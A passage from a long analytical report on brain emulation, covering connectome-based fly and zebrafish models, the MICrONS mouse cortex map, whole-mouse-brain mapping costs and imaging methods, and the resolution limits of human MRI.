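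The fly and worm tests were too different to show that wiring predicts more in flies than in worms. Randi and colleagues measured the size of the effects between thousands of pairs of worm neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied fly reflexes. Even strong activity in the sugar neurons made only 455 of the fly model's neurons fire, or 0.4%. The other 99.6% could be modeled badly without affecting the feeding results.

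*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests why a partly wrong model can still predict a reflex correctly. It treats the wiring as a system of linear equations and finds that activity in this system divides among small, nearly independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If living flies work this way, researchers could model one circuit accurately at a time. But the finding comes from the wiring, and only experiments that stimulate neurons across the brain can confirm it.

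### Training the missing numbers on a task

Shiu and colleagues gave all neurons the same properties. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let the properties vary and used a computer to find them. Their model of the part of the brain that detects movement seen by one eye has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. This wiring is highly regular, so they pieced it together from maps of small areas and repeated it across the eye.

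The wiring stayed fixed. The unknowns were how fast each type of neuron responds, its resting voltage, and the effect of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. All neurons of one type shared the same values, which left only 734 numbers to find. Lappalainen and colleagues used standard deep-learning methods to adjust these numbers, rather than fitting them to recordings of neurons. They trained the network on film clips until it could estimate how everything in the picture was moving. A second, smaller network translated the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion. It received the activity from only a single instant, so it could not detect motion by itself.

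The team trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of living flies. Some neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The models' typical prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference researchers had measured. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's motion detectors, and which responds to bright edges and which to dark ones.

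Lappalainen and colleagues then tested whether the network needed both the wiring map and training on the task, and found that it did. With the correct wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the network still predicted responses to brightening and dimming well, but it predicted responses to direction badly. When they trained it on the task but specified only which types of cell connect, without the wiring of individual neurons, it predicted neural activity poorly.

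Good performance on the task did not always mean that a model had the right mechanism. For one kind of T4 cell, which responds to upward motion in real flies, the 50 models fell into three clusters. One preferred upward motion, another downward, and a third had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the correct cluster beat the downward one by less than half a per cent. One recording from a living T4 cell is enough to identify the correct cluster. Keeping only the models in that cluster also gave the right answer for two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, whose responses are swapped in the downward cluster. When the wiring is known, a few well-chosen recordings can therefore help predict how other cells respond.

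This approach requires a task that researchers can write down and score, and few brain regions have one. Motion detection is such a task, and biologists already knew that this circuit performs it. Nobody can yet write an equivalent task for the parts of the brain that control whether a fly courts, fights or sleeps. The visual model detects only motion, although the real circuit does other things. This model, too, leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

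### Has anyone emulated a fly?

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, grooms and feeds. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The simulation used the brain model that Shiu and colleagues had published in 2024, and Shiu is now a senior scientist at Eon. The new part was the link between brain and body, which the company had not released at the time, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

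The most detailed description of that link comes from a technology site, Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026), and is worth treating with some caution. It makes it possible to sort the parts by origin:

| Part of the simulated fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | Measured, from FlyWire's map |
| Excitatory or inhibitory signs | Predicted from the images by software |
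| Neuron equations | One simple rule for every cell |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' network, trained on motion detection |
| Taste and touch | Designers chose which sensory neurons each event excites |
| Steering, walking speed and feeding | Designers chose a few output neurons to read |
| Body | A physics model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as contact with food into input for chosen sensory neurons, and turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. The neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, another sets forward speed, and MN9 extends the proboscis. These choices are reasonable because experiments had linked the neurons to those actions, but they mean that people decided in advance which movements the brain's activity would produce.

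The claim is weakest where it concerns the legs. FlyWire's map leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs. Other software, presumably supplied with the body model, had to convert a signal for "faster" or "left" into movements of individual joints. The realism of the walk is therefore evidence about that software, not about the copied brain. A team at DeepMind had already trained an artificial network to control a simulated fly body without using a connectome.

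Futurism also says the brain model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the model's 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the light-activation tests, which measured whether real flies raised the proboscis, not how well the simulated fly walks or grooms. Eon could test its claim quite easily by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding. If the simulated fly still walked up to its food and ate it, that would show that the wiring does not guide it there.

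I would call the Eon fly a simulation with a real fly's wiring rather than an emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, because there is no evidence that it reproduces the internal causes of most fly behavior. It does reproduce some of the causes of feeding and grooming at the level of single neurons, and it does so in a body, which few models do.

In September 2026, after the male map's release, programmers posted videos of fly brains playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of these projects do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration, in which a fly appears to play a rhythm game, said that it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly sees.

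A more careful hobby project shows how easy such a model is to run and how much its builder must add. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a model of the male's whole nervous system, with Shiu and colleagues' neuron settings, connected to a webcam and a small walking machine. Ordinary image-processing code calculates motion in the image and passes the result to the T4 and T5 neurons, so the model skips the circuit that computes motion in a real fly. The program combines the activity of the leg motor neurons on each side into one speed for the left motor and one for the right. The machine's motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance, which other hobby projects had omitted. By its maker's measurements, the model runs 1.46 times faster than real time on a single consumer graphics card.

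### Recording and mapping the same fish

None of these fly models can use recordings of neural activity from the fly whose wiring it is based on. The larval zebrafish could fill this gap. At about a week old, it has roughly 100,000 neurons, and its brain is so small and transparent that a microscope can film almost all of it while the fish is alive. Researchers can then preserve the same fish and map its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that teams had imaged several whole larval brains in enough detail to show synapses, and that software had traced the neurons, but that proofreading was still under way.

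The films of brain activity record calcium, which rises and falls over a large fraction of a second, whereas a spike lasts about a millisecond. Asimov Press mentions recordings of larval zebrafish at 200 frames per second, but these cover only about 1,000 neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

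These slow recordings are still good enough to test forecasts of brain activity. In 2025 researchers at Google and their partners released ZAPBench, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark. They had recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours, at about one frame per second, while showing the fish moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. Each model receives a stretch of this activity and forecasts every neuron's activity over the next 32 frames, or about half a minute. Its score is the average difference between the forecast and the recording. The benchmark also leaves one kind of scene out of the training data to test whether a model has learned something general about the brain or only how the brain responded to familiar scenes.

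The first models did better than simple guesses, such as assuming each neuron will stay at its recent average. The best forecasts came from a network that worked directly on the three-dimensional film, so it could use the neurons' positions and their neighbours' activity. Most of the others received only a list of activity levels for each cell. The film-based network's advantage was clearest when it had only a few frames to forecast from. The benchmark's makers still saw plenty of room for improvement.

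Whether wiring improves the forecasts is still unknown. ZAPBench used a fish whose brain was also being mapped, so that later models could include its connections, but the first results came before the map was ready. A convincing test would compare the same model with the fish's true wiring, with shuffled wiring and with no wiring. The true wiring would have to beat the shuffled wiring too, because even a shuffled map might help by limiting how many connections the model can learn.

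The gain from wiring may be modest at first. A signal can cross dozens of synapses between two frames, so the recording cannot separate the individual steps that a wiring map describes. A neuron's recent activity may also contain most of the information useful for predicting its next few seconds. Wiring should help more with predicting what happens when someone stimulates or silences a neuron, because past activity is then a poorer guide. ZAPBench does not test such predictions, so a high score has the same weakness as the forecasts of the worm networks that learned from recordings alone.

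### The scarce input below a million neurons

Computing is no longer a serious obstacle for brains of this size. Even the slow software that Shiu and colleagues used took only about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate a second of fly brain activity. Mapping the wiring is harder and still takes years, though teams have now done it for several flies and know how to do it again.

Researchers lack measurements from living neurons, above all in animals whose wiring is also known. The failures of Shiu and colleagues' model point to missing facts about neurons, such as how active they are at rest, which receptors they have and which neuropeptides they release. Mapping more synapses would not supply these facts. As with the worm, researchers also need to stimulate neurons and record what follows.

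One could call this a shortage of understanding, since better theory might let researchers infer the missing facts from a neuron's shape, genes or function. Lappalainen and colleagues did something like that for motion vision, but only because decades of recordings had shown what the circuit does and gave them results to check their inferences against. Theorists have far fewer recordings of most other fly circuits.

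The Allen Institute's May 2026 article gives an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains. The date for the fly will probably depend on recording neural activity, because no one has yet recorded every neuron in an adult fly's brain at once.

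## The mouse and the cost of mapping a mammalian brain

Unlike modellers of the worm and the fly, who have wiring maps but lack recordings, modellers of the mouse don't yet have a map. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fruit fly, but its brain is more than 10,000 times as large because a typical mammalian neuron is much bigger and branches more widely. The methods that produced the fly's map also work on mouse tissue, and one team has used them on a cubic millimetre of cortex. The main obstacles to mapping the rest are money and labour, and published cost estimates range from about $100 million to more than $20 billion.

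### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, set up a consortium called MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) to collect something close to it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. The paper has more than 90 authors, and the work moved between three main sites.

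At Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, the team filmed the brain of a living mouse whose excitatory neurons glowed when calcium rose inside them. The mouse had its head fixed in place but could walk on a treadmill while it watched film clips, computer-generated scenes and moving patterns. In 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each, the team recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring areas. They showed each of six short clips ten times in every session to check that neurons responded reliably.

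The mouse then went to the Allen Institute, where a machine cut the filmed tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick, at an average of one every 37 seconds. Staff watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several sections in a row would have left a gap in every fibre that passed through them. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph 26,652 of the sections. Software at Princeton University then aligned the images, traced the cells and found the synapses.

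The sample measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, and its raw images fill two petabytes. It contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons at about 120,000. The consortium's map was still unfinished after nine years. By January 2025 people had proofread the axons (output fibres) of about 1,700 neurons, or 1–2% of the total.

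### What the wiring and the recordings showed together

Smaller experiments had found that neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex connect more often if they respond to similar things. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used the MICrONS data to test whether this holds across the layers of the cortex and between its areas.

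The team manually matched 13,952 neurons in the films with the same neurons in the electron microscope images. They then proofread the axons of 148 neurons and found 4,811 partners whose responses they also knew. They had recorded some 76,000 neurons, but following thin axons took so much labour that they could use only 148 as starting points.

Ding and colleagues tested whether similar neurons connect simply because axons tend to grow into regions where neurons are alike. They compared each of the 148 neurons with three groups: the neurons it connected to, neurons whose input branches came within five micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse, and neurons in the same area that never came so close. The connected neurons were more similar to the source neuron than those in the second group were, both within and between areas, so the region an axon grows into does not fully explain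 the similarity. Pairs with more similar responses also tended to have larger synapses.

The measure of similarity came from a "digital twin", an artificial neural network trained on the mouse's recordings to predict how each neuron would respond to any video. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes this network. Ding and colleagues gave it 250 new ten-second clips and compared the neurons' predicted responses. The twin also let them separate what a neuron responds to from where in the field of view it responds. Only similarity in what neurons respond to predicted synapses beyond what closeness already explained.

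They also found a second pattern, in which the partners of a source neuron resembled each other more than their individual resemblance to it would explain. Artificial networks that the team trained on a simple classification task developed both patterns, and removing connections between similar units harmed their performance more than removing random connections. This suggests that the patterns are useful for computing, but nobody has tested this by removing the corresponding connections in a mouse.

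The Blue Brain Project filled in wiring by rule, placing synapses where branches passed close together. These results show that a model based on closeness alone would miss a real regularity, but the new rule only changes the probability of a synapse. Within the primary visual cortex, Ding and colleagues found about one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres of input branch that ran within five micrometres of an axon, so most close passes produce no synapse. A modeller who knew the rule would still need a map to find out which ones do. The finding also comes from one mouse and covers only excitatory neurons.

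### From one cubic millimetre to a whole brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 460 cubic millimetres, roughly 500 times that of the MICrONS sample. Mapping it with the same methods would therefore need about 500 times the resources.

| | MICrONS sample | Whole brain, at 500 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope time | 2.5 years | 1,250 years |
| Raw images | 2 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes |
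| Neurons | 120,000 | 60 million |
| Synapses | 523 million | 260 billion |

With 250 microscopes of the kind that MICrONS used, the imaging would take five years. Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at the same amount of data using a different calculation. If each image point covers a cube ten nanometres across and takes up two bytes, 500 cubic millimetres contain 5 × 10¹⁷ points and require 1,000 petabytes, or one exabyte. Compression could reduce this to about eight petabytes, since one method has shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons.

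The estimated neuron count is close to the true figure of 70 million partly by luck. About 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is small and densely packed, and fewer than nine million are in the cortex. This distribution affects the budget because most estimates of the cost per neuron come from large cortical cells.

### Where the money goes

Mapping with an electron microscope takes six steps.

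1. **Fixing.** Technicians pump chemicals through the blood vessels to preserve the brain's structure, then stain the tissue with heavy metals, which make cell membranes visible. The chemicals have to soak in evenly. Samples a millimetre thick give reliable results, so a team would first have to divide a mouse brain into slabs without losing fibres at the cuts.
2. **Slicing.** A diamond knife cuts each slab into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some laboratories instead use a beam of ions to remove 5 to 20 nanometres from the surface at a time and photograph what it exposes, which shows finer detail in depth.
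3. **Imaging.** An advanced microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and about as much again to maintain for three to five years.
4. **Aligning.** Software shifts and stretches the images until each fibre lines up with itself in the next section. Misalignment is a leading cause of later errors, though in some recent work only 0.06% of image pairs were truly misaligned.
5. **Tracing.** Neural networks decide which points in the images belong to the same cell. People who did this by hand in an early fly project needed about 11 hours per neuron.
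6. **Proofreading.** People find places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two neurons together, and correct them.

Proofreading costs the most, because a program that is almost always right still makes many mistakes along a long fibre. An axon one millimetre long crosses 25,000 sections, each 40 nanometres thick. If software follows it correctly from one section to the next 99.99% of the time, it will make an average of 2.5 mistakes and trace the whole axon without error only about 8% of the time.

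Zanichelli and colleagues report an expert estimate that correcting the local part of one cortical pyramidal neuron's axon in the MICrONS data takes about 40 hours. The average neuron in FlyWire's fruit fly map took 28 minutes. At $10 an hour, 40 hours would cost $400, and all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $28 billion at that rate. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, so $400 is probably too high for the many simpler cells in the cerebellum. But the 40 hours cover only the part of the axon near the cell body, and many axons in a whole brain would run far beyond a cubic millimetre.

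### Three estimates for the whole mouse

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a report on what a complete map of the mouse brain would require. The table compares the report's main figures, as given by Asimov Press, with later ones. A dash means that no comparable figure is given here.

| | Wellcome Trust (2023) | Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) | Asimov Press (2026) |
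|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 20 for about five years | 20 for about four years, or 40–50 for five | — |
| Data | 500 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes | — |
| Imaging cost | $200–300 million | — | — |
| Proofreading cost | $7–21 billion | Over $1 billion at current prices | Small, if automation succeeds |
| Whole project | Up to 17 years | — | About five years; $100 million to the low hundreds of millions |

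The first two estimates roughly agree about imaging. Storing one byte per image point instead of two would explain the difference in data volume. The number of microscopes needed depends on how fast they run in practice. Zanichelli and colleagues' lower figure assumes that each microscope records 200 million points a second, the top of the range they consider typical, day and night for four years. At half that speed, the same 20 microscopes would need eight years.

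The imaging budget also assumes that the project owns its microscopes. Twenty of the most expensive machines would cost $200 million to buy and about as much again to maintain. Zanichelli and colleagues also give running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those rates, running 20 machines continuously for four years would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion.

The estimates differ far more about proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues give a figure of over $1 billion, citing a 2023 report by Jefferis and colleagues that appears to be the Wellcome report itself. Wellcome's range starts at $7 billion, which is consistent with "over $1 billion", but a funder would plan very differently for each figure. Spread over 70 million neurons, Wellcome's range comes to $100–300 per neuron and the $1 billion figure to about $14. In Wellcome's budget, proofreading costs at least 23 times as much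 as imaging, so a map for $100 million is possible only if software does nearly all the proofreading.

### Does the falling cost per neuron reach the mouse?

Optimism about mapping the mouse brain rests partly on falling costs. In 2025 dollars, the cost per finished neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first worm map to about $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the same research, projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. At that price, a mouse map would cost $70 million and a human one $86 billion. The summary's target budgets are $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, or about $14 and $1.16 per neuron.

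The projected fall in cost is much faster than the historical one. Between 1986 and 2025 the cost fell 165-fold, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. At the historical rate, it would reach $14 around 2040 and $1 around 2060.

The historical rate is itself uncertain because the chart rests on best estimates for three animals (worm, fly and zebrafish) and experts' views of current costs. The animals' neurons differ in size and each project used different equipment, so the fall in cost reflects the change of animal as well as better technology. The zebrafish projects had not finished proofreading when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Across the three large fly maps, the human work per neuron did not fall.

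Mapping a mouse brain is more expensive than the trend suggests because mouse neurons are larger. Asimov Press puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At the historical rate of decline, that cost would not reach $14 until the late 2050s.

Cost per unit of volume gives another check. A larval zebrafish brain occupies up to about 0.08 cubic millimetres and holds roughly 100,000 neurons, or about 800 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron. A mouse brain has about 6,600 cubic micrometres per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping the fish brain would cost $10 million, or $125 million per cubic millimetre. At that price per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain would cost about $58 billion, eight times the $7 billion estimate at $100 per neuron. Neither figure is a good forecast, since a large project would spread its fixed costs over more tissue, but the gap between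 them shows that cost per neuron doesn't account for the much larger volume of tissue per neuron in a mouse brain.

The cost could still fall suddenly. A trend based on manual proofreading is a poor guide to costs once software does the work, so the case for a cheap mouse map depends on whether particular new methods perform as well on whole brains as they have on samples.

### Automated proofreading

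The largest reported saving comes from PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google Research described in a 2025 preprint. Older tracing software decides whether two fragments belong together mostly from the images around the point where they meet. PATHFINDER generates many possible ways to assemble the fragments. A second network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores whether a larger stretch of each assembly has the shape of a real neuron. A join that gives an axon an impossible branch gets a low score, even if the images look continuous at the join.

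According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the preprint reports an 84-fold increase in the amount of tissue that people can proofread in a given time. Asimov Press gives the new rate as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, which implies about 800 an hour before. If these are hours of human work, they allow a rough calculation for a mouse brain, rounded up to 500 cubic millimetres:

5 × 10¹¹ µm³ ÷ 800 µm³ per hour ≈ 625 million hours, or $6.3 billion at $10 an hour

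5 × 10¹¹ µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour ≈ 7.4 million hours, or $74 million

The first result falls just below Wellcome's range, which suggests the two sets of figures are compatible. The second is less than Wellcome's imaging budget, but it still represents about 3,700 years of full-time work. If PATHFINDER worked equally well everywhere, proofreading would no longer be the most expensive step.

That condition is far from certain. The gain comes from one set of high-quality images, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that other teams still need to confirm it on different tissue and microscopes. Missing sections and other imaging defects are a main cause of the errors people have to correct, and a project lasting years would have many such defects. Problems during cutting and imaging divided even the MICrONS data into two blocks, and Ding and colleagues used only one.

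Better images and better tracing have together produced more modest gains. In a recent sample of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, proofreading one type of pyramidal axon took a fifth as much work as before. The same improvement in the cortex would cut the cost per neuron from $400 to about $80, but 70 million neurons would still cost $5.6 billion.

Automation alone also cannot bring the cost down to $1 per neuron. Wellcome's imaging budget is $3–4 per mouse neuron, so imaging would have to become cheaper too.

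### Cheaper and faster imaging

Multi-beam electron microscopes split one beam into many, each of which scans a small patch of tissue. Zeiss had built a 61-beam machine by 2015, and the latest have 91 beams. They can record 3.6 billion points a second in short bursts, but over months of work, changing samples and other interruptions reduce this to between 100 and 200 million. At 200 million points a second, one machine could image about six cubic millimetres a year, about 17 times as much as each MICrONS microscope did. This is why a plan to image a whole mouse brain can use 20 microscopes instead of several hundred. However, only a handful of facilities have several of these machines.

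Expansion microscopy uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Light cannot separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres, so the tissue first has to swell in a gel. In LICONN, a method that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, the tissue grows about 16-fold in each direction. An ordinary spinning-disk light microscope can then distinguish details that were about 20 nanometres apart sideways, or 50 in depth, before expansion. The team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours and traced its neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscope projects.

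At that speed, one light microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain, compared with 80 years for a 91-beam electron microscope at its best. Light microscopes are far cheaper, so a project could buy many more of them. But the project would also have to handle more material, because expanding the tissue 16-fold in each direction increases its volume about 4,000-fold and turns a mouse brain into roughly two litres of gel.

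Faster light microscopes exist, but they have not yet achieved this resolution. ExA-SPIM, which costs between $175,000 and $250,000, imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. After fourfold expansion, it can distinguish details 250 nanometres apart in the original tissue, or about 1,000 nanometres apart in the gel. LICONN's microscope had to distinguish details about 320 nanometres apart in its gel, so a team can't expect the same map from imaging LICONN's tissue with ExA-SPIM. ExA-SPIM's developers are working on a new lens and greater expansion, which should bring the resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres.

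LICONN also provides information that electron microscope maps lack. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that mark gap junctions between support cells called astrocytes. They also trained a network to predict where some of these proteins lie from the structure alone, which could let a larger project use fewer stains. Such labels may matter as much to a modeller as the saving. In the fly model, a wrong assumption about whether one transmitter excites or inhibits spoiled the predictions about bitter taste.

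X-rays offer another way to avoid cutting thousands of thin sections, because they pass through several millimetres of tissue. One team used them to image blocks of 0.3 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre at a resolution finer than 100 nanometres. Another used specially hardened, frozen samples to reach 40 nanometres, fine enough to see single synapses. Researchers have also imaged a whole mouse brain with X-rays, but only in enough detail to show cells. Nobody has yet achieved the finer resolution across such a large volume. The work usually needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and researchers already compete for time on these machines. High doses of X-rays also damage the tissue, so stronger beams alone won't make it possible to image a whole brain in fine detail.

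### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make tracing errors easier to repair by marking the neurons. In its PRISM method, viruses carry the genes for 18 proteins into the brain of a living mouse, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. The team then expands the tissue fivefold and stains it in several rounds, each revealing some of the proteins. If tracing software loses a fibre at a damaged section, it can search the other side for a fibre with the same protein combination.

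In about ten million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did. The software could also match pieces of a neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, which no method based on shape alone could do.

If each protein is either present or absent, 18 of them allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Even if the viruses spread these evenly among 70 million neurons, about 270 neurons would share each combination. That may be tolerable, since two neurons with the same barcode will usually be far apart, and software can also use a fibre's position and direction to distinguish them. Each added protein doubles the number of combinations, so 27 proteins would give more combinations than the mouse has neurons.

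Delivering the barcodes is harder. The viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better viruses injected into the blood reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. The proteins must also spread to the far end of each axon, or the barcode there will not match the one in the cell body. Until E11 Bio or someone else solves both problems, barcodes can help trace some neurons in a region but cannot replace proofreading for a whole brain.

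### Who is paying for a whole mouse brain

The largest public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. The NIH promised $150 million over five years to 11 projects that develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. That is less than Wellcome's estimate for the imaging alone. The programme was meant to test the methods on a small part of the brain first. According to Asimov Press, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

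Two of the projects aim to map volumes about ten times as large as the MICrONS sample:

| Lead institution | Target | Funding | Position in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, with Google Research and others | 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, including proofreading | $33 million | Apparently continuing without NIH support |
| Allen Institute | Up to 10 cubic millimetres of a circuit linking the cortex with deeper regions | $6.1 million in the first year | Planned to run for five years with two 91-beam microscopes |

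According to Zanichelli and colleagues, changes in NIH priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the Harvard project's funding. Its technical work continued, but a map that needs steady funding for five to 17 years is vulnerable to such changes. Ten cubic millimetres is about 2% of a mouse brain, so even if both projects succeed, a complete map would have to be roughly 50 times larger than either of theirs.

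Other plans depend on the new methods. E11 Bio hopes to make whole-mouse maps feasible within a few years, and Asimov Press expects that each further mouse might cost only tens of millions of dollars once a project has paid for its microscopes. The State of Brain Emulation Report suggests a first mouse map as one of the projects that a funder could support with $100 million or more. None of the programmes described here has a budget to map a whole mouse brain.

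A funder could speed up much of this work by buying microscopes and hiring proofreaders, but recording the neurons' activity is harder to speed up with money. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. The largest recordings sample about a million cortical neurons, or 1.4% of all the neurons in the brain, about twice a second. For most of the others, modellers will have to infer activity from a neuron's shape, its connections and perhaps some labelled proteins.

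## The human brain and the resolution of scanning and recording

Researchers can record activity in a mouse's brain, then kill the animal and slice the same brain for microscopy. With people, they must either scan a living brain from outside the skull or examine dead tissue under a microscope, which shows details thousands of times finer.

### What a scan of a living brain shows

The sharpest images of whole living brains come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). A strong magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water, a pulse of radio waves disturbs them, and the scanner picks up the faint signal they emit as they recover. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes, called voxels, and records one average brightness for each, so details smaller than a voxel are lost.

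Hospital scanners have magnets of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T), the unit of magnetic field strength, and a standard clinical scan has voxels one millimetre across. The strongest scanner for people, a French machine called Iseult, works at 11.7 T. *In vivo imaging of the human brain* (Boulant, Mauconduit and colleagues, 2024) contains Iseult's first images of living brains. The finest had voxels of 0.19 by 0.19 by 1 millimetre and took about five minutes. In *Motion‐ and Field‐Robust Mesoscopic Whole‐Brain T2\*‐Weighted Imaging* (Serger, Stirnberg and colleagues, 2026), the same machine scanned whole brains with cubic voxels of 0.3 millimetres in five and a half minutes.

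Weaker magnets have produced smaller voxels, but they needed more time. Lüsebrink, Sciarra and colleagues (2017), in *T1-weighted in vivo human whole brain MRI dataset*, reached 0.25-millimetre cubic voxels at 7 T by scanning one man for a total of eight hours over three months. *Rapid Whole Brain Motion-robust Mesoscale In-vivo MR Imaging* (2025) relies more on software. A 7 T scanner imaged one person's brain from 15 angles in about 34 minutes, in slices two millimetres thick. A program then combined the views and improved the resolution across the slices elevenfold, to about 0.18 millimetres.

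The table estimates how many neurons and synapses a voxel holds by multiplying its volume by the densities found in H01, a cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped with an electron microscope. H01 contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The table also includes a brain scanned after death, from *7 Tesla MRI of the ex vivo human brain* (Edlow, Mareyam and colleagues, 2019).

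| Scan | Voxel, in millimetres | Scan time | Cortical neurons per voxel | Synapses per voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulant and colleagues, living, 11.7 T | 0.19 × 0.19 × 1 | 5 minutes | 580 | 5.4 million |
| Serger and colleagues, living, 11.7 T | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 5.5 minutes | 430 | 4 million |
| Lüsebrink and colleagues, living, 7 T | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 | 8 hours | 250 | 2.3 million |
| *Rapid Whole Brain*, living, 7 T | about 0.18 in each direction, after software | 34 minutes | 90 | 900,000 |
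| Edlow and colleagues, dead, 7 T | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 100 hours | 16 | 150,000 |

These counts are rough. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports that H01's neuron density was about a third below an earlier estimate for the same region, so the true counts could be 50% higher. *World premiere living brain imaged with unrivaled clarity*, an announcement from CEA, the French agency that runs Iseult, puts "a few thousand neurons" in a voxel of 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre, while H01's density gives 640. CEA probably used an average for the whole brain. Spreading 86 billion neurons over about a million cubic millimetres gives some 3,400 per voxel, but most of those neurons are in the densely packed cerebellum.

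Either way, the gap in resolution is enormous. Experts at the 2008 roadmap's workshop wanted a scan resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, and a 0.25-millimetre cube contains about 10¹³ boxes of that size.

### Signal, scan time and movement

A smaller voxel contains less water and so gives a weaker signal. Scanning for longer helps, because random noise partly cancels out, but only in proportion to the square root of the time:

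signal-to-noise ratio ∝ voxel volume × √(scan time)

Lüsebrink and colleagues note that their voxels were 64 times smaller than a standard one-millimetre voxel, so matching the standard voxel's image quality by traditional methods would take 64², or about 4,100, times as long. Halving a voxel's width cuts its volume eightfold and multiplies the scan time by 64. Shrinking their voxels to 0.01 millimetres, about the size of a cell, at the same quality would lengthen the scan from eight hours to roughly 220,000 years, and it would still not show synapses.

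A stronger magnet increases the signal. Boulant and colleagues took images at 3, 7 and 11.7 T in the same time and with similar contrast, and the voxels shrank from 0.25 to 0.11 to 0.04 cubic millimetres. A fourfold increase in field thus reduced voxel volume sixfold. Liu, van Gelderen and colleagues (2025), in *Mesoscopic whole-brain T2*-weighted and associated quantitative MRI in healthy humans*, found 42% more signal relative to noise in the outer grey matter at 10.5 T than at 7 T, partly because of better receivers. Even if the signal grew with the square of the field, which is a generous assumption, imaging 0.01-millimetre voxels in eight hours would take a magnet of about 875 T. Engineers are planning a 14 T magnet next, as *Germany’s journey toward 14 Tesla human magnetic resonance* describes.

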